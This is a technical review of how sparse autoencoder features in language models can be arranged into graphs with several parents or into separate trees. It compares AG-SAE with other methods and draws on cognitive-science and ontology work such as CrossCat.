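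Suppose the activation for a whale is m + s + w, as before. A small dictionary has a mammal feature, m, and a sea-creature feature, s. A larger dictionary has a whale feature that represents the whole sum by itself. The support scores for the whale feature are then:

| Parent set | Support |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| mammal | 0.33 |
| sea creature | 0.33 |
| mammal and sea creature | 0.67 |
| two copies of mammal | 0 |

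The correct pair of parents does best. Two copies of the mammal feature, perhaps from different dictionaries, do worse than one because their sum contains too much of m. The whale feature also passes the last test, because its two parents leave a third of the activation unexplained. A red-triangle feature would fail that test if "red" and "triangle" already reconstructed the activation perfectly. The test resembles the earlier distinction between inheritance and mere combination, although with a threshold of 0.03%, almost any remainder is enough to pass.

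AG-SAE then builds the graph by accepting candidate sets in order of support, highest first, and skipping any set that would create a loop. It adds all the links in a set together. A feature gets no parents if none of its candidate sets passes.

The coverage threshold is much looser than the usual definition, in which a parent is present whenever its child is. At 40%, "pet" could become a parent of "dog" if enough texts about dogs were about pets. But a strict threshold would reject true parents, because absorption leaves gaps in where they activate.

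The coverage test also builds in the all-parents assumption. An enzyme feature could not have both "protein" and "RNA molecule" as parents, because the two are rarely active together on an enzyme. Since most enzymes are proteins, AG-SAE might well make "protein" the only parent, and the graph would not show the exceptions.

### Parent sets and pairwise links

Most earlier feature graphs were built by evaluating each link separately. In the whale example, two copies of the mammal feature each look like a reasonable parent, so a pairwise method could accept both and record two parents where there is only one concept. A method that scores whole sets of parents can detect that the second copy adds nothing.

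Shen and colleagues compared assembling parent sets from separate links with choosing whole sets, using the same fixed dictionary and possible parents for both. They counted a set as predictively valid if it predicted the child's contribution on unseen text better than no parents, any smaller subset or other sets of the same size. Among features with several parents, 34.80% of the sets assembled from separate links were valid, compared with 66.13% of those chosen whole. The shares that were valid and also left the child something to add were 31.68% and 64.25%.

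Since the dictionary was the same, the gain comes entirely from the choice of parents. Some of this gain follows from the design, because the measure compares sets in nearly the same way as the selection rule. The experiment shows that the chosen sets still score well on new text, but it did not measure whether they make more sense to a reader.

Another way to judge possible neighbours together is to predict each feature from many others at once, with a penalty that drops the redundant ones. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* takes this approach. A forum post, *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, describes an early trial on an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 27B. The trial repeated the procedure on 30 samples and on shuffled versions of the same data. It found 204,609 links at least once, but the shuffled data suggested that about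 196,000 of them were due to chance. Of the 57,047 links found at least twice, only about 2,000 were likely to be due to chance. Links selected jointly therefore still need to be checked on fresh data.

The post also warns that a stable graph need not be faithful to the network. This also applies to AG-SAE, which stops when few parent sets and feature contributions change from one cycle to the next. In the main experiment, the last cycle changed 3.06% of the parent sets, within the limit of 5%. Shen and colleagues prove that the graph eventually stops changing if the dictionary settles and no decision falls exactly on a threshold. Their proof does not show that the dictionary will settle or that the final graph is correct.

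### Moving content from child to parents

During retraining, extra loss terms push the dictionary to satisfy the tests that the graph just passed. One term rises when a parent is inactive on an input where its child is active. These terms encourage the all-parents rule without enforcing it, and AG-SAE scales them to supply about 3% of the gradient. They can also make a wrong link look more convincing, because they train the supposed parent to activate with the child.

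AG-SAE also looks for consistent reconstruction errors on inputs where a child and its parents are all active. It assigns these errors to an existing feature that fits them or creates a new feature for them. It made 12,245 such corrections in the first cycle and 12 in the last.

The part of retraining aimed directly at absorption is called realignment. It splits the child's direction into parts that lie along its parents and a remainder r:

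d_c = Σ δ_p d_p + r,

where each δ_p is zero or positive. Substituting this into the sum of the child's and parents' contributions gives

z_c d_c + Σ z_p d_p = z_c r + Σ (z_p + δ_p z_c) d_p.

On the left, the child carries some of its parents' content. On the right, the parents carry that content and the child keeps only what is specific to it. Both sides are the same vector, so the reconstruction does not change.

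Dictionary B from the earlier example shows the effect. Its sea-creature feature is inactive on a whale, and its whale feature has direction (s + w)/√2 and coefficient √2. If "sea creature" is a parent of "whale", then δ for that parent is 1/√2. Realignment raises the sea-creature coefficient from 0 to 1 and leaves only w in the whale feature, which turns dictionary B into the faithful dictionary A.

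Reconstruction loss therefore cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* makes the same point for a feature with one parent. Sparsity favours B, while a graph that links "sea creature" to "whale" favours A. If the link is wrong but the directions overlap, realignment moves content to the wrong feature, and the reconstruction does not reveal the error.

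AG-SAE could not find this repair using dictionary B alone. The sea-creature feature is inactive on every whale, so it has zero coverage of the whale feature and cannot become its parent. AG-SAE needs another dictionary in which the sea-creature feature still activates on whales, such as one too small to include a whale feature. This may be why only 0.33% of the links in its main graph join two features of the same dictionary.

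Links between dictionaries complicate the identity, though, because each dictionary reconstructs the activation on its own. Moving content from a child in one dictionary to a parent in another would change both reconstructions. AG-SAE therefore writes the child's direction during retraining as a sum of its parents' directions and a remainder, rather than overwriting the coefficients. Errors in the child's contribution then also adjust the parents' directions. After retraining, AG-SAE converts the sum back into a single direction, which may still contain some of the parents' content.

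The procedure reduced absorption in a separate experiment, in which Shen and colleagues took a fully trained SAE, chose parents once and applied one realignment update. The average absorption score on the first-letter spelling test fell from 42.08% to 28.11%, while explained variance changed by only 0.00004.

### The graph for Gemma-2-2B

The main experiment used activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B on a general text collection. In the final graph, 19,912 features (64.82%) had neither parents nor children. Another 3,715 had children but no parents, 5,421 had one parent, and 1,670 had several. So 23.55% of the features with at least one parent had more than one.

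Of these 1,670 features, 1,239 had two parents and 431 had three, the most that AG-SAE allows. The graph has 9,192 links. Reducing it to a forest would leave one link for each of the 7,091 features with a parent, removing about 23% of the links.

Before graph-guided training began, 782 of the 3,125 features with parents (25%) already had several parents, so the training did not create this pattern. Training more than doubled the number of features with parents, but the share with several barely changed. The selection rule was the same throughout, so it could still explain this share.

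Among features with at least one parent, those in the smallest dictionary were the most likely to have several (48%, compared with 19% in the largest). This is surprising if small dictionaries hold the most general concepts, which one would expect to have fewer parents. In 27.87% of the links, the parent came from a larger dictionary than the child. These links may be right, because dictionary size is only a rough guide to how general a feature is. But small dictionaries also tend to blend correlated concepts into one feature, and a blend of two such concepts would look like a child of both.

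Most links also explain little. When the researchers removed a child's contribution, its parents accounted on average for 9.12% of what was then missing from the reconstruction, up from 4.56% before graph-guided training. Some of what was missing is error that no feature explains, so these figures probably understate how closely parents and children are related.

### How the links compare with other methods

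Shen and colleagues sampled 800 links to single parents. For methods that allowed several parents, they also sampled 400 sets of two parents and 400 sets of three. They tested predictive validity, whether the child added to the reconstruction, and whether a language model judged that the relation made sense. In this table, the columns for several parents cover only features with several parents, and "all tests" covers the whole sample. All values are percentages.

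| Method | Several parents: predictive | Several parents: child adds something | Several parents: makes sense | All tests | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 97.00 | 91.88 | 75.00 | 69.56 | 9.16 |
| Standard SAEs, pairwise links | 32.63 | 65.75 | 58.25 | 40.63 | 51.39 |
| Matryoshka, read as a graph | 35.38 | 57.00 | 35.00 | 25.44 | 12.71 |
| Matryoshka, read as a tree | – | – | – | 22.38 | 12.71 |
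| HSAE | – | – | – | 51.13 | 10.24 |
| Tree SAE | – | – | – | 18.75 | 5.11 |

All these methods explained between 66% and 68% of the variance, so reconstruction quality was almost no guide to the quality of the links.

The Matryoshka rows come from the same dictionary, so comparing them shows the effect of extra parents alone. The share of links that passed all the tests differed by only three percentage points.

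Both use the similarity score from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The score compares the child with one possible parent at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a second parent adds to the first. Allowing several parents therefore helps little unless the method also chooses them better.

Similarly, much of AG-SAE's lead over the tree methods comes from choosing better parents rather than from allowing more of them. The reported figures imply that 74% of its single-parent links passed all the tests, compared with 51% for HSAE, which could have represented those links too.

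The test of predictive validity also favours methods with separate dictionaries. In the faithful dictionary A, the whale feature contributes only w, which is at right angles to m and s. The mammal and sea-creature features are the correct parents, but they would fail the test because they cannot predict any of w. AG-SAE, HSAE and the standard SAEs all use separate dictionaries, while Matryoshka and Tree SAE each use one dictionary in which parents and children together produce the reconstruction.

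This cannot explain everything, because the language model's judgement did not depend on the directions. The model accepted only 23% of Tree SAE's links and 30% of the single-parent links in the Matryoshka graph, compared with 77% for AG-SAE. However, *Tree SAE* reported that its built-in links were more coherent than pairwise ones, using a test closely related to its training. Each method has done best in the comparison run by its own designers, and Grandien and colleagues still regard the best way to extract a hierarchy as an open question.

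Qwen3-30B-A3B judged the links and also wrote the feature descriptions. The judging was blind to which method had produced a link, but Shen and colleagues report no check of the verdicts against people's. The standard also varied with the number of parents. A child with one parent had to be a subset or a more specific version of it, while a child with several parents could be a "specialization, intersection, or combination" of them. "Red triangle" would pass as a child of "red" and "triangle", so the score of 75% does not show how many of these features represent kinds with several parents.

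### Other models and data

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on biomedical abstracts and on a second model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, for which they used two larger dictionaries:

| Setting | Features with parents | Share with several parents | Passed all tests, one parent | Passed all tests, several parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, general text | 7,091 | 23.55% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, biomedical text | 7,459 | 24.82% | 71.75% | 60.75% |
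| Qwen3.5-2B-Base, general text | 9,562 | 32.81% | 63.13% | 62.25% |

The biomedical run suggests that features with several parents are not just a product of mixing many subjects in one text collection. The Qwen run changed the model, the layer and the dictionary sizes together, so it is unclear why its share is higher. AG-SAE found similar graphs in both runs, but neither included competing methods, so it is unclear whether AG-SAE still outperforms them in these settings. Both models have only about two billion parameters, and larger ones may organise their features differently.

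### Three parents for "appellant"

Shen and colleagues examine one feature in detail, chosen because its legal vocabulary is easy to interpret. It is active on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal in court. One of its three parents is active on appellate expressions, another on "appeal" and related words, and the third on terms for parties to a lawsuit.

The child was active on 484 of about 4.9 million tokens, and all three parents were active on 442 of those (91.32%). The three parents together predicted 55% of the child's contribution, compared with 45% for the best pair and 25% for the best single parent. A tree allows only one parent per child, so it would have to drop two useful links.

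However, the feature looks more like "red triangle" than "whale", because it almost coincides with the overlap of its parents. All three parents were active together on 448 tokens, and the feature was active on 442 of them (98.66%). "Whale" is narrower than the overlap of "mammal" and "sea creature", which also includes seals.

The parents leave 45% of the child's contribution unexplained, so the child is not purely a combination of them. On tokens where all four features are active, adding the child also lowers the reconstruction error by about 6% of the error with no features. But the unexplained part may represent only the word "appellant". A feature for a word can carry information that its parents lack without representing a separate kind of thing.

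The three links also mean different things. An appellant is a party to a lawsuit but not an appeal, so only one of them is an "is a" link. "Tennis racket" similarly has one parent for what it is and another for what it is about. The links still correctly describe when the features are active together, which is what someone navigating the dictionary needs, but they are much weaker evidence that the network places appellants under several broader kinds.

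One could check the other 1,669 features the same way, by measuring how often each child is active when all its parents are. A value near 100% would suggest that the child is a combination of its parents, and a much lower one would suggest a narrower concept within their overlap.

### Whether the extra parents make the difference

The fourth premise concerns the damage a tree does to the features, and here the evidence for graphs is weaker. AG-SAE had far less absorption than the standard SAEs, but HSAE, which allows only one parent, came within about one percentage point of AG-SAE. Tree SAE had the least absorption of all. Shen and colleagues attribute that partly to its having only about 41 active features per token instead of 50, but absorption usually gets worse when fewer features are active, so Tree SAE's strict gate is a more likely reason.

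The spelling test also detects harm to a second parent poorly, because it checks only letter features. A tree that puts "short" under "starts with S" can do well on the test even if its feature for words about size is inactive on "short".

AG-SAE's features also had stronger effects on the model's behaviour. Adding the most relevant feature for a letter to the activation raised the model's score for that letter, relative to the other letters, by 4.79 on average, compared with 4.22 for the standard SAEs. Removing it lowered the score by 3.91, compared with 3.23. Both effects were stronger for 21 of the 26 letters. Continuing ordinary training from the same starting point did not produce a similar gain, so something in AG-SAE's procedure was responsible.

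The extra parents may not explain AG-SAE's results. AG-SAE also selects links, retrains and adds features differently from the other methods, and none of the reported comparisons limits it to one parent per feature. Testing AG-SAE with that limit would isolate the effect of allowing several parents, especially if the test measured how often a feature like "sea creature" activates on whales when the only parent of "whale" is "mammal".

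## Several separate trees instead of one graph

A graph represents whales as one node with two parents. An alternative is to keep two trees, one for ancestry and one for habitat, and describe whales by their place in each. No node then needs a second parent, and someone looking for sea creatures would find whales in the habitat tree.

### Learning several classifications at once

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain how people classify the same things in several ways. A learner could use the properties that depend on ancestry to find categories such as mammals and birds, or use those categories to identify the properties, but finding both at once is hard. *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) introduced CrossCat, a model that does this.

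CrossCat starts from a table that records which objects have which properties. It sorts the properties into groups and gives each group its own partition of the objects. It looks for the combination that makes the following probability high:

P(s, w₁, w₂, … | D) ∝ P(s) × P(w₁) × P(w₂) × … × P(D | s, w₁, w₂, …)

Here D is the table, s is the grouping of the properties, and each w is the partition that belongs to one group.

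The terms P(s) and P(w) favour few groups and few categories without fixing either number. Suppose i − 1 objects already have categories. The next object joins an existing category of n objects with probability n/(i − 1 + α) and starts a new one with probability α/(i − 1 + α). The same rule assigns properties to groups. The researchers set α to 0.5 throughout.

The last term favours categories whose members have the same properties. With the researchers' settings, a property shared by all four animals in a category contributes a factor of 0.35, while one shared by only two contributes 0.015. A second partition therefore has to explain the data much better to justify its complexity. In an artificial example with eight objects and six properties, a solution with two partitions was about 1.9 times as probable as a simpler one with a single partition.

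For a more realistic test, Shafto and colleagues used 22 animals and 106 properties, and had one person judge which animals have which properties. CrossCat found three groups of properties. One group, which includes "has lungs" and "lays eggs", divides the animals into mammals, birds, invertebrates, and reptiles with amphibians. Another, which includes "swims" and "hunts", divides them roughly into prey and predators of the land, water and air. Seals are with bats in the first partition and with penguins in the second. The third group contains properties that are little help in predicting any other, and it puts nearly all the animals together.

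The researchers then asked 25 students to sort the animals, and a set of musical instruments, in as many ways as seemed important. For each pair of items, they compared how often people put the two together with each model's prediction. The correlations were:

| Model | Animals | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| CrossCat | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| A single partition | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Pick similar properties, then sort the objects by them | 0.70 | 0.85 |
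| Sort the objects, then sort again by the properties left unexplained | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Using several partitions clearly helps with the animals but hardly matters for the instruments. The case for learning properties and categories together is weaker, because the model that picks properties first does almost as well as CrossCat. In both domains, though, CrossCat beat that model on the 25 pairs where their predictions differed most.

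CrossCat's partitions are flat, so these results support several classifications rather than several trees. Kemp and Tenenbaum's earlier method could find a single tree for animals. Neither study tested two trees side by side.

### Deriving overlaps from single-parent trees

Ontology engineers arrived at a similar design for practical reasons. In 2003 Alan Rector, who worked on medical ontologies, recommended that editors write only single-parent trees by hand. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows logically from a set of definitions, then derives the overlaps.

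An editor would put "whale" under "mammal" in a tree of animals, put "sea" in a separate tree of habitats, and record that whales live in the sea. If the editor also defines a sea creature as an animal that lives in the sea, the reasoner can infer that whales are sea creatures and add the second parent.

The finished hierarchy is still a graph, but nobody has to maintain its extra links by hand. To add "marine mammal", an editor writes one definition, and the reasoner then finds whales, seals and every other member whose habitat is recorded. An editor who added those links one at a time would probably miss some. The separate trees are also easier to reuse, since an ontology of plants can use the same tree of habitats.

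WordNet could be partly converted in this way. Koeva and Hristov wanted each noun to have a single parent so that it could automatically inherit one semantic class, which helps predict, for example, which nouns can be the subject of "cook". They relabelled silicon's link to "semiconductor" as a function. If someone also defined a semiconductor as anything with that function, a reasoner could restore the parent that Koeva and Hristov removed.

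This practice requires editors to decide which concepts are only combinations of others. "Marine mammal" is a combination because it means any mammal that lives in the sea. That description also fits seals, so it isn't enough to define "whale". An editor therefore has to give "whale" its own node and state its habitat as a separate fact.

### What separate trees would permit in a dictionary

No published SAE seems to use one tree per facet, so the following is an inference from work on categories and ontologies. Each feature would belong to one tree, and a child could be active only if its parent was. Features from different trees could combine freely, so the number of permitted supports would be the product of the numbers for the individual trees.

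An ancestry tree might have features for mammals, fish and crustaceans, and a habitat tree might have features for sea and land. If at most one feature per tree can be active, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible supports, compared with 32 for five unrestricted features. "Mammal" and "sea" together represent marine mammals, which therefore need no feature of their own. Using separate trees takes fewer features than giving each combination its own, and the difference grows with the number of trees, because each new tree adds only a few features but multiplies the number of combinations.

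HSAE and *Tree SAE* can already learn a forest, so using separate trees is less new than it sounds as a rule about supports. The new requirement is that each feature describe only one facet, so that a combination appears as several active features rather than as a node.

### When a combination needs its own feature

Whales are harder than marine mammals because they have properties of their own, and the direction for those properties has to go somewhere.

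Some of these properties fit into a single tree. Whales, dolphins and porpoises inherited their blowholes from a common ancestor, so a feature for that branch can go under "mammal". Whaling concerns what people do with animals, so it could go in a third tree, next to other kinds of hunting. A whale would then be represented by a combination of places in three trees.

However, separate trees put a whale feature under "mammal" and leave "sea creature" in another tree, the same arrangement that let the whale feature absorb "sea creature" in dictionary B. They remove the need for a marine-mammal feature, but don't by themselves keep the sea-creature feature active on whales. Training would also have to penalise similarity between directions in different trees. This would discourage dictionary B's whale direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "sea creature", but it would also discourage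 any true features in different facets whose directions happen to be similar.

Other properties depend on two facets. For example, an animal has blubber because it is both a mammal and aquatic. CrossCat cannot represent this because it assigns each property to one group. Shafto and colleagues, who give this example, suggest but did not test a rule by which an animal is expected to have blubber only if its categories in both partitions allow it. In a dictionary, the equivalent is a feature that requires both "mammal" and "sea". This is the all-parents rule again, so the separate trees would need at least a few links between them.

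One could test whether a combination has content of its own by comparing average activations:

r = sea mammals − land mammals − sea crustaceans + land crustaceans

Woodlice are land crustaceans, so if each activation is the sum of one direction for ancestry and one for habitat, the directions cancel and r is zero. If sea mammals also have a direction for blubber, r equals that direction. A clearly nonzero r would justify an extra feature, but it could also come from something peculiar to woodlice, so the test should use several comparison groups.

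A second SAE can sometimes split features that the first one merged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the feature directions of another SAE. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Those parts also describe Max Planck, so a dictionary that contained only them could not distinguish him from Einstein.

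### A design that gives every pair a feature

KronSAE, the closest existing design, takes the opposite approach to combinations (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*). It divides its encoder into many small blocks. Each block has two short lists of units, and every pair with one unit from each list gets its own feature. The feature's coefficient is √(uv) when the units' values, u and v, are both positive, and zero otherwise, so a feature can be active only if both of its parent units are.

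In one version, each list had four units, so a block had eight units and 16 features. A dictionary of 16,384 features needed only 8,192 encoder units. Kurochkin and colleagues found that KronSAEs tended to have less absorption than standard SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and they suggest this is partly because each feature needs two active parents.

But the units are not interpretable facets. One unit responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual matters. Its pairs with three of its four partners each responded to one of these meanings, but its pair with the fourth responded to medical terms for steroids and hormones, which neither unit seemed to represent. The features for pairs were much easier to interpret than the units. The units also have no directions of their own in the decoder, so KronSAE has no separate "sea creature" feature. KronSAE shows that training can work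 with pairs of parents, but not that training would find ancestry and habitat as the parents.

### Unknown and correlated facets

Ontology editors choose their facets, but an SAE would have to discover them. CrossCat can infer how many facets there are, and Mansinghka and Shafto (2015, *CrossCat*) applied a general version of it to tables of up to 10 million cells, including voting records and gene expression measurements. That is still small for an SAE, because a table of that size would cover a dictionary of 16,384 features on only about 600 inputs.

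The categories in a facet may also overlap, in which case they don't form a partition. Shafto and colleagues note that people tend to put a food in one category by type but in several by occasion, since a food can be both a snack and a healthy food. They suggest that such categories may belong to different systems, which is reasonable but increases the number of facets.

Correlation between facets is a more serious problem. Most mammals live on land, so an SAE can save an active feature by merging "mammal" and "land". Suppose a share c of mammals live on land, the two directions are at right angles and of length one, and each active feature costs λ. Replacing the mammal feature with a merged one saves λ on every land mammal. On a sea mammal, the best the merged feature can do is activate at half strength, which leaves an error of 1/2. Merging therefore lowers the total loss when

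λ > (1 − c)/(2c).

If half of all mammals lived on land, λ would have to exceed 0.5. If 98% did, any λ above about 0.01 would be enough. An SAE with room for one more feature can avoid the error altogether by keeping a mammal feature that is active only on sea mammals, and so not on dogs.

Merging facets can reduce the number of active features even when the facets are independent. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. With six separate features, each object activates two, while with nine combined features, such as "blue square", it activates only one. They conclude that larger SAEs will tend to learn combinations.

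Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that a good enough dictionary recovers the most common features separately if each feature is sometimes present without each of the others. Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until they need to describe a tree on its own, which requires a second word meaning "no sidewalk". "Mammal" and "land" meet the condition because whales are mammals that don't live on land, and many birds live on land but aren't mammals.

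However, the proof covers only dictionaries in which small sets of directions are linearly independent. This excludes the nine-feature dictionary, because blue square + red circle equals blue circle + red square. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this condition. The proof also assumes that the strengths of features vary independently, which makes a merged feature a poor substitute for two separate ones.

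Peng and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, which would be surprising if larger dictionaries mostly replaced separate features with combinations. The larger SAEs were also allowed more active features. In one case, a general feature had split in mid-sized SAEs, but the split disappeared when those SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. The amount of merging may therefore depend more on the limit on active features than on dictionary size.

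Even a dictionary that separated the facets perfectly wouldn't show which values belong to the same object. For example, a red triangle beside a blue square activates the same four features as a blue triangle beside a red square. The dictionary also wouldn't show that the model uses separate facets, because activations can have structure that the model doesn't use, a point made in a discussion under the forum post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

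### Separate trees compared with a graph

A general graph is more flexible than separate trees. It can contain any set of them, and it can also represent that whales live in the sea or that blubber depends on two facets. Separate trees need extra links to represent such facts, and enough extra links would turn the trees back into a general graph.

Separate trees are easier to read as long as the facets have obvious names, because each tree covers one facet and a reader can ignore the rest. A general structure can become very deep. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) used concept lattices to train image classifiers, and the lattice for one dataset had 26 levels. But separate trees would help a reader little if training produced trees that mixed several facets, as KronSAE's units mix several meanings.

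Separate trees also make the links easier to learn, because the search covers only single parents and not the far more numerous pairs of parents. But they require deciding which features belong to the same facet, which is harder than learning the links and isn't needed with a graph.

A mixed design seems more promising than either extreme. It would start with separate trees and add a feature with several parents only where combining those parents leaves something unexplained. Ontology editors do something similar when they give "whale" its own node but define "marine mammal" as a combination of other concepts. It would still be hard to decide how much must be left unexplained, since even the "appellant" feature, which almost coincides with the overlap of its parents, is not purely a combination of them.
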